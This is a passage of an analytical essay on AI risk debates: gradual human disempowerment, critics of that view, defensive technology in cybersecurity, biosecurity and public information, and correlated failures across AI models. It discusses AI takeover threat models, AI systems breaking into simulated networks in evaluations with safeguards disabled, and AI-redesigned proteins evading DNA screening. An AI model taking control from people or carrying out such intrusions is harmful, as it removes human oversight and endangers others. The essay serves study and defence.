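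The comparison may also understate the problem. Even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries, teach its children and serve in its army, and its ruler has to keep at least some of them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could do without nearly all of them. No such state has ever existed, so oil states can only show what happens when a government depends less on its people.

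### What recovery times leave out

Suppose a benefits agency takes ten days to recover from a computer outage. It buys AI systems that restore its records and decide claims, and recovery now takes two days. Over the same period, the share of claims that people decide falls from 90% to 30%. Judged by recovery time, the usual measure, the agency has become much more resilient, and it would score the same if people still decided 90% of claims.

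The fall from 90% to 30% is not necessarily a loss of influence, because parliament may still write the rules and staff may still decide every difficult case. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly argues that deferring to AI does not in itself disempower individuals. It becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own.

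A better test for the agency is whether people can still change what it does. Suppose parliament extends a benefit to people who care for a sick relative. People have kept control if staff can alter the system, check whether carers are getting their money and correct mistakes. If staff can only pass on the request and accept the software's report that all is well, people have lost much of that control, even if the agency never goes offline again.

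Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience, which requires a system to keep its identity, does not clearly cover this loss. The agency still pays benefits, and its organisation chart may look the same, but it has lost one feedback. Clerks used to complain when they saw a rule produce absurd results, and ministers had to take some notice because nobody else could do the clerks' work. Whether the definition covers the loss depends on whether that feedback was part of the agency's identity. The same question arises for an economy that keeps growing after it stops responding to people.

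Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a concept that helps here. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop in which they or their systems sense what is happening, decide what to do and act.
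- Their responses must be varied and powerful enough to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system must have goals that fit with the overall goal and with each other.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The agency's managers may have gained control over opening hours while parliament and claimants lost control over who gets paid. They also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it, for example if nobody can redirect a set of interconnected automated systems.

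This suggests that the definition should also require a resilient institution to preserve people's ability to set and change the goals it serves, and should specify which people. Otherwise a ministry could meet the definition by keeping three senior officials in charge of everything.

The definition also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the agency had ten outages and automated a little more after each one, so that the human share fell six percentage points each time, from 90% to 30%. A reviewer who compared the agency before and after any single outage would find a slightly smaller human role and a faster service, and might well approve. Only a comparison with the original agency would reveal the full 60-point fall. The formula for expected harm from the first section has a similar gap, because it starts with the chance of a shock and so leaves out drift that happens without one.

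### Small harms and a final trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

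Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and criminals break into household devices such as fridges and mirrors and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Fake recordings are so common that people struggle to agree on what happened. Governments, including democratic ones, watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might manage any one of these problems, but Kasirzadeh worries that they make each other worse, for instance when citizens resist surveillance and their government responds with more of it.

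She draws the path to collapse as a zigzag because she expects local recoveries along the way. A country could repair its grid after every attack and still become more fragile. Recovery times might give some warning of this. In some ecosystems, recovery from small disturbances slows as a tipping point approaches. If societies behave similarly, increasingly long outages would be a reason for alarm. Disempowerment might give no such warning, since the benefits agency recovered faster as people's role in it shrank. Disempowerment also needs no trigger, and it may not end in what an economist would measure as a collapse.

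Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with gradual, systemic harm but disagree with her about the cause. They write that her account still relies largely on attackers such as cybercriminals. They worry instead about the current path of capitalism, with people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They think the resulting harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

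They state this last judgement without arguing for it at length, in an essay that sets out a worldview and does not try to answer every objection. The history of past technologies supports their view. The Industrial Revolution, for example, brought harsh working conditions and great inequality, but societies eventually reformed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the cause, though, is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than to Kasirzadeh's. Kulveit and colleagues attribute disempowerment to firms pursuing their own interests, without an attacker or an AI system acting against human control. The two camps disagree about whether those firms and the governments that regulate them will still need people. If they do, people will keep the means to push back, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the harm has limits.

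### Objections and replies

Several critics accept that institutions behave well partly because they need people, but they expect a few humans to end up with power rather than none. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since AI-run companies would still have owners who received the profits. The critic also asked what would stop a politician from campaigning against a system that built more AI while voters starved, and requested a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with no human in charge.

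One of the paper's authors conceded in reply that the paper has too little on how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and added that they care about the problem partly because it makes a takeover more likely. They expected the critic's assumptions about AI rights to break down first. If AI systems could own property, a company's shareholders would not have to be people.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, gave two historical examples in his interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings started with absolute power and ended as figureheads. These examples show that holding wealth and power at the start of an economic transformation guarantees little. But English kings lost much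 of their power abruptly, through a civil war and a revolution, and both the kings and the aristocrats lost power to other people. So the critics seem right that there is stronger reason to expect power to become concentrated than to expect humanity as a whole to lose it. The difference may not matter much to most citizens, since they lose their influence either way.

Another critic in the same discussion doubted that the problem could arise if developers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intend, at little extra cost. The critic argued that an owner who disliked where things were going could ask the AI for advice and follow it. Kulveit responds by asking whose intentions these would be. The most capable systems will probably have been built by a powerful company or government, after years of relying on weaker AI that had already changed its incentives. Even an AI that served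 one person faithfully might not help enough, because if that person preferred not to think about politics, the AI could respect that wish until it was too late. Loyal assistants also wouldn't necessarily stop an arms race, because each side's assistant may advise its owner to keep up.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared our aims might handle complex problems better and so increase our effective control. On this view, keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake. Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

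This disagreement is partly about values. 80,000 Hours notes that some forms of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI expertly runs a society of happy people. Buterin would still object, because he values agency for its own sake, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to remain in control. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could accept such a future if it was reliable. But people who had lost the ability to change course would have no remedy if the AI proved less benevolent than they had thought.

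Davidson also suggests dealing with these problems as they emerge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts them with an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, where it may be too late to act once the danger is apparent. This argument is strong for jobs, because mass unemployment is hard to miss and voters would demand action while they still had some power. It is weaker for decisions inside organisations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may shrink in steps so subtle that people cede their authority before they notice.

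In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that in reality people interpret a technology, organise for or against it, and change its course. They may also act on expectations alone. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over may react long before it could.

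The timing of opposition to AI matters a great deal. Workers in the Industrial Revolution won reforms partly because factory owners needed them, and a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. If opposition comes early, as Jedlička expects, it could prevent the worst outcomes, but it might be ineffective twenty years later. He doesn't offer this as reassurance, because he thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from social conflict over AI's expected arrival. A society worried about gradually losing influence could therefore cause a sudden shock.

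### Whether slow diffusion is an answer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They once listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as which defendants will reoffend or which children are at risk. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, and none use modern AI methods. A more complex tool, which Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools.

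These examples support the claim that modern AI methods diffuse slowly, but they are less reassuring about human influence. The institutions on the list had already based decisions about people's lives on simple formulas, so an organisation doesn't need advanced AI to reduce the role of human judgement. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence.

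Slow diffusion gives people more time. If the human share of an institution's decisions falls from 90% to 30%, the change takes six years at ten percentage points a year and thirty years at two.

A slower change takes longer to detect, but it is safer for an institution that measures its human share regularly and keeps its old figures, because the institution will have lost less by the time it notices. Suppose a yearly survey measures the human share with a margin of error of three points, so that two surveys must differ by more than about four points before anyone can be confident of a real change. A decline of ten points a year shows up after one year, when the institution has already lost ten points. A decline of two points a year takes three years to show up, but by then the institution has lost only six points. For an institution that doesn't measure its human share, the slow change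 may be more dangerous, because after thirty years most of its staff will never have worked any other way.

Slow diffusion doesn't remove the incentive to replace people, though. If every firm still gains by automating one more decision, a thirty-year transition will lead to the same outcome as a six-year one unless someone uses the time to change the incentives.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that automating a task makes it cheap, and that people then move on to tasks that nobody has automated yet, some of which may not exist today. Human work therefore need not become superfluous, even if AI one day does everything that people do now. If they are right, institutions will always need people for something, and the central step of the disempowerment argument fails, whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. Kulveit and colleagues assume instead that AI will eventually be the more competitive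 choice in almost every role, including the new ones.

People have found new work after every earlier wave of automation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But each of those technologies could do only some of what people do, so that record is weak evidence about one that could learn a new job as quickly as a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their account to a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people still control it, and they say they do not know what comes after that.

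## Defensive technology in computing, biology and public information

Even if people keep control of AI, some of them will use it to attack others. Defensive technology is meant to make those attacks fail, and Buterin thinks it also helps to keep societies free. In *d/acc* he argues that decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects general conflict that ends with the strongest party in charge. Someone may also offer to protect everyone else and then never give up the power this gives them. His examples of places where defence is easy are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where people long stayed out of reach of the lowland states.

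Two mountainous regions are weak evidence for the theory that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. North Korea is very hard to invade, yet its people aren't free, and the Dutch are free despite living in a flat country. Who can defend themselves, and against whom, seems to matter more than terrain. Buterin partly acknowledges this when he contrasts Switzerland with the medieval castle, which was excellent for defence but served the lord who owned it.

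One way to think about the offence-defence balance is to compare the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one. Burglary, for example, gets harder with better locks and easier with cheap lock-picking tools. When a technology helps both sides, as many do, the outcome depends on who uses it first and how quickly they can act on the results. Software is the clearest case, because a tool that finds flaws in a program works for attackers and defenders alike.

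### What happened with earlier bug-finding tools

Programmers have had automated tools for finding security flaws for decades. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an algebraic unknown and works out which values would lead the program into each part of its code. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call such tools superhuman, since they find flaws on a scale no person can match, and point out that anyone could download them for free. Defenders ended up gaining from them because they had the same tools as the attackers and better access to the systems they were testing, and because the security industry paid for much of the development.

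Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks call for extraordinary government powers over what companies may release. They answer that society has already absorbed one jump from human to superhuman bug-finding without such powers. They don't claim that it was painless. Attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar point about the easy-to-use hacking kits of the 2000s, such as Metasploit. Both attackers and serious defenders used them, and the disruption is often worst before defenders adapt.

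For AI to follow the same path, defenders must get it no later than attackers do, and they must be able to fix what they find. So far they have often got it first. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. In *The Monks and the Machine*, Karpf describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini used Anthropic's Claude Code to examine part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run on. Claude Code found a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network, and that human reviewers, automated analysis and security audits had all missed since 2003.

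Carlini's result is good news for Linux, but it weakens the comparison with fuzzers a little, because AI evidently finds flaws that they missed. A bigger difference is that a fuzzer only finds a crash. A skilled person then had to work out whether the flaw was exploitable, write the attack and find a way through the rest of the network. AI models can now do all of that, so the history of fuzzers is a poor guide to what will follow.

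### AI as an attacker in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin,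 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9 pointed out important conditions on those results in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026): the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, and a well-run company might notice an intruder in that time. The safeguards matter less in the long run, because people can strip them from an open-weight model. If open models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, the gap Epoch AI estimated in October, criminals could have a similarly capable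 model around the middle of 2027.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models carry out an attack step by step. Companies originally used these frameworks to test their own defences. Attackers now pair them with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

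According to the NCSC, the weaknesses these attacks exploited were not new, the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But AI agents search exhaustively and without pause, so they find a forgotten password or a single unprotected server.

If AI makes weaknesses easier for attackers to find, defenders have to meet a higher standard. Suppose a hospital's network has 40 weaknesses and the staff fix 38 of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other two, the chance of finding at least one is 19%. If AI raises that 10% to 60%, the 19% rises to 84%, even though the staff are doing the same work as before.

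The NCSC's advice is hard to reconcile with the Zero Energy result, because the people who built Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and the models still got in. The most likely explanation is that most criminals use much weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, good practice is enough for now but may not be once open models catch up, and organisations will depend more on noticing intruders quickly. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

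Official bodies mostly expect attackers to gain more at first. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has said he expects this because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert consultation, says attackers will have the advantage in the near term but suggests that AI could favour defenders in the longer term, with sustained investment. It also says there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so nobody can be very precise about the current balance.

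### Why repairs fall behind

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The repair rate is therefore about 4%. The true rate may be higher, since maintainers could have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But even if they had fixed five times as many, almost four-fifths would still be open.

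Large projects can do better than small ones at fixing vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel's developers patched more than a thousand in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Many smaller projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't read hundreds of reports a month, let alone act on them.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. A maintainer has to confirm the report, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. The National Academies observe that AI easily reduces much of an attacker's work, whereas patching and response need care and coordination between teams.

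Suppose an attacker and a software company start looking for the same flaw on the same day, and each takes 20 days to find it. The attacker needs another 20 days to write an attack. The company needs 15 days to write and test a patch, and its customers take 60 days to install it. The attack is ready on day 40 and the customers are safe on day 95, so they are exposed for 55 days. Now suppose AI cuts the search to one day for both, the writing of the attack to one day, and the writing and testing of the patch to 11 days, but customers still take 60 days to install it. The attack is ready on day 2 and the customers are safe on day 72, so they are exposed for 70 days, even though the company finishes its patch sooner.

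Buterin (2025) proposes finding the flaws before anyone installs the software. *My response to AI 2027* criticises a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Buterin concedes that a brilliant bug-finding tool would do a lot of damage if only attackers had it. But if everyone has one, he expects developers to run it on all their code before release, so attackers who run it later find nothing. In the example above, that would remove the 60 days of installation. He expects some bugs to survive, mainly where it is hard to specify what people want the software to do, or where nobody thinks security matters much.

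He admits that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity, and his main evidence, a trend of falling bug rates that an AI research tool compiled for him, is weak. The basic argument still seems sound for new software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier also expects defenders to have the advantage there, but he is less confident about conventional software already in use, where slow patching and old code make defence harder. Defenders may therefore win eventually but still face a dangerous decade, because organisations will keep running today's programs for years.

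Organisations with the oldest equipment and least money will be exposed for longest. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. The NCSC warned in 2025 of a growing gap between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that can't (*UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*). The agency's chief has since blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

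Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, suggest that customers could use AI to patch software themselves without waiting for the vendor. But these patches may be wrong or clash with other software, and it isn't clear who would be liable. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants governments to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools, instructions and technical support. Buterin has floated the harsher idea of holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it in a catastrophe. Companies would certainly take notice, but a school that can't afford new equipment couldn't afford the damages either, so liability would work better alongside the support Nouri proposes than instead of it.

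Defenders can't simply copy what attackers do with AI, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* stresses. An attacker's agent can try again after a mistake, but a mistake by a hospital's defensive agent may cut off the computers in intensive care. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes three jobs for defensive AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them automatically. Automatic response is the hardest to get right and gives the AI the most authority.

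### Defences against disease

Defenders have more opportunities to stop an attack in biology than in computing. AI can give a would-be attacker information, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. A hacker can copy a program to a million computers at once, whereas a biological virus has to be made and then spread from person to person.

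Screening is meant to stop an attacker before the virus exists. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and companies that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences before making it. Nouri proposes building a defensive AI into the production line to halt any order that contains toxin genes or suspicious combinations. But screening recognises only sequences that resemble something in the database. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that the screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Attackers can also avoid screening if they find a company that doesn't do it.

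Wastewater monitoring can warn of an outbreak once people are infected. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill, so one sample can cover a whole district without anyone visiting a doctor. If each case infects 2.5 others, a warning that comes two rounds of infection sooner means responding to about a sixth as many cases. PCR, the standard laboratory method, finds only sequences the laboratory already knows to look for, so laboratories need other techniques to catch an entirely new virus, as Buterin notes.

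Air cleaning works on any airborne germ, including one nobody has identified. Filters and ventilation remove particles, and UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, inactivates viruses in the air. Good masks also work against unknown germs, if people stockpile them at home or in warehouses before an outbreak.

Buterin thinks the effects of such measures multiply. He suggests a fourfold reduction in transmission from better air, threefold from immediately telling infected people to isolate, and 1.5-fold from a modest boost to the immune system. Together that is an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles from spreading, but that is true only towards the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so a tenfold reduction would leave between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading.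 The measures also overlap somewhat, because filtering the air in an office adds little if infected people are already at home.

His pandemic of 2042, in which home testers and filtered air stop a new virus without a lockdown, depends on the same multiplication. Suppose each case infects 2.5 others, and air filtering cuts this by 40%, to 1.5. If 60% of people also follow a precaution that is 70% effective, such as wearing a mask when a tester detects the virus, the remaining infections fall by 42% (0.6 × 0.7), to 1.5 × 0.58 = 0.87 per case. The outbreak shrinks because each case now infects fewer than one other person on average.

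| Measures | People infected by each case | Cases in the tenth round, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 million |
| Precaution only | 1.45 | 41,000 |
| Filtering only | 1.5 | 58,000 |
| Both | 0.87 | 250 |

Neither measure stops the outbreak alone. The calculation also supports Buterin's political argument better than Switzerland does, because it shows how a defence that requires no action from the public can reduce the need for compulsion. Without filtering, 86% of people would have to follow the precaution before the outbreak began to shrink, and a government might well decide it had to force people to comply. With filtering, 48% is enough, which leaves room for people who refuse.

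The figures are based on people mixing at random. If those who ignore the tester mostly meet each other, the virus can keep circulating among them. A more contagious virus would also spread despite this combination of measures. If each case infected four others at the start, the same measures would reduce that number only to 1.39.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin adds that his biological defences depend on computing and public information. They work only if an attacker cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. For example, a pocket air tester that downloads updates could be hacked, and it helps only if people trust its warnings.

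### Defences for public information

Buterin's favourite example of an information defence is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A note that only one political side likes therefore usually isn't shown, however many people vote for it.

Community notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, but they often arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts and compared them with estimates of what would have happened without a note. Reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note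 arrived. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai and colleagues, 2024), found no clear overall fall in engagement with misleading posts and suggested that notes came too late.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes users proposed on X never appeared publicly. Some of them were presumably bad, but a system that waits for opponents to agree will be slowest on the most divisive subjects, where a correction might do the most good. X has since begun letting AI systems write notes, which could make corrections faster, while people continue to rate them.

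Prediction markets address uncertain forecasts more than false claims. A contract might pay $1 if at least 10,000 people catch a new virus. If it trades at 60 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 60%, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. This gives people a reason to be accurate, which social media mostly doesn't do.

A rich trader can still move the price in a prediction market, at least for a while. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump, and observers argued about whether the price reflected knowledge or just money. Trump won, but one result isn't enough to settle that argument. Prediction markets also need questions with a clear answer by a certain date, such as "Will there be 10,000 cases by June?" A question like "Has the health ministry stopped listening to patients?" would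 work only if somebody first found a way to measure it.

Neither tool does much about an AI system that argues with one person in private, because there is no public post to correct and each person may hear a different argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

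Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. One point could still decide a close election, if the result holds for other issues and for a chatbot that millions of people use. But the larger effect came from open argument, so a rule that made chatbots disclose their aims would probably leave most of AI's persuasive power in place. It isn't clear that we should want to remove all of it, since some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

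Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices, acts in their interests, and warns them about scams, rumours and manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He accepts that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and some programmers, whose decisions matter most. That makes sense in an emergency, though it is odd for a programme that aims to spread power. He also wants a more fragmented internet, so that no single network shapes everyone's opinions.

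A personal AI would need to be good at arguing to talk its owner out of a belief. The owner would then depend on it to decide which sources to trust. Open code and local operation make it less likely that a company is secretly steering the AI's advice, but they don't make the owner any better at judging that advice.

### Which defences the camps could share

The strongest practical agreement is probably on finding and repairing flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for this. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every attacker, and secure software helps protect them. Kulveit and colleagues don't advocate it, but their argument gives them no reason to object.

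The same goes for clean air, wastewater monitoring and stocks of masks, which protect everyone in a building or district whether a virus comes from a laboratory or an animal. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically recommend DNA screening. Buterin might hesitate if one government body decided what every laboratory could order, but he would probably accept a shared public database that each company checks for itself. Community Notes and prediction markets are cheap and voluntary, so all three camps could support trials of them, though the evidence so far gives little reason to expect much from Notes.

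Optimists and structural-risk theorists are less likely to agree on who should run the defences. Futurescot reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks nationally. This might well be the quickest way to protect a small hospital that will never have its own security team. But Buterin worries that an advanced AI could take over a centralised defence and turn it into a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues would also have reason to ask who could overrule the system once officials no longer understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor want many organisations to share the work, though they admit that the US government isn't known for being good at that kind of coordination.

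All these measures defend against a particular threat, such as an intruder, a virus or a false claim. Gradual disempowerment may involve none of them. A hospital could have flawless software, filtered air and well-informed staff, and still hand one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper and usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Resilience does have a role in both, but diffuse risks like gradual disempowerment require tools other than bug-finders and air filters.

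Defence could also help indirectly. People who feel safe have less reason to accept emergency powers, and a government that can stop an outbreak without compulsion has less need to create the means to compel people. But some defences add to the problem. If attacks take minutes, a hospital will be under pressure to let an AI system decide which computers to disconnect, because a human would take too long. There is a small example even in Buterin's 2042 scenario, where a personal assistant AI checks data on air quality and infections and recommends only the safest restaurants to its owner, who has an immune condition. Most people would be glad of the help, but they would be choosing from a list the AI had drawn up.

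## Redundancy, open models and distributed control

Any of these defences can fail, so it makes sense to have more than one. Engineers call this redundancy. Suppose a hospital uses two AI systems to check prescriptions, and each misses 1 in 100 of the dangerous ones. If the systems fail independently, both will miss 1 in 10,000 dangerous prescriptions.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as an error in a drug database that both consult. That cause alone makes both systems fail 0.1% of the time. The other misses, 0.9% for each system, coincide by chance another 0.008% of the time. The joint rate is then about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the misses were independent. This is common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several backups fail at once. A third system that used the same database would hardly help, because the joint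 rate can't fall below 0.1%. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth of the misses to a hundredth would lower the joint rate to about 0.02%, so the hospital would do better to make its two systems less alike than to buy a third.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this problem wherever many services rely on one AI model. They compare it to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, could exploit the same flaw on a huge number of them. Similarly, an attacker who finds a weakness in a popular model can use it against every product that runs on that model. They see this as a reason to oppose nonproliferation, which would leave fewer models to choose from.

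### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Using several models instead of one may help less than expected, because they may fail together. Decades ago, software engineers tried a similar remedy, having separate programmers write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

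In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models write 69 versions of the program and ran the 48 that passed an initial test on the same million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But about two-thirds of the groups never failed, so the rest averaged about 415 failures. Someone who picked three versions might get an almost perfect backup or a nearly useless one. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which human programmers could have misread too.

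Using different models makes failures less alike, but still far from independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions of a program raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

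More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies.

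Those models are old now, but newer evidence points the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of the 15 were presumably weak, which also lowers a vote's accuracy. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't identify which one.

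*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement between models depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. If a question is hard, or one wrong answer is especially tempting, even unrelated models will often fail together. The cause makes little difference to the hospital, since a dangerous prescription gets through either way, but it does affect the remedy. If the shared failure comes from the question itself, a more varied set of models won't help much, and a pharmacist might make the same mistake.

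Similarity isn't always harmful, either. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. But firms have good reason to agree about an applicant who doesn't suit the job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that using one algorithm for all decisions in a field such as hiring or lending is less of a problem than critics suppose, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to miss out on every opportunity.

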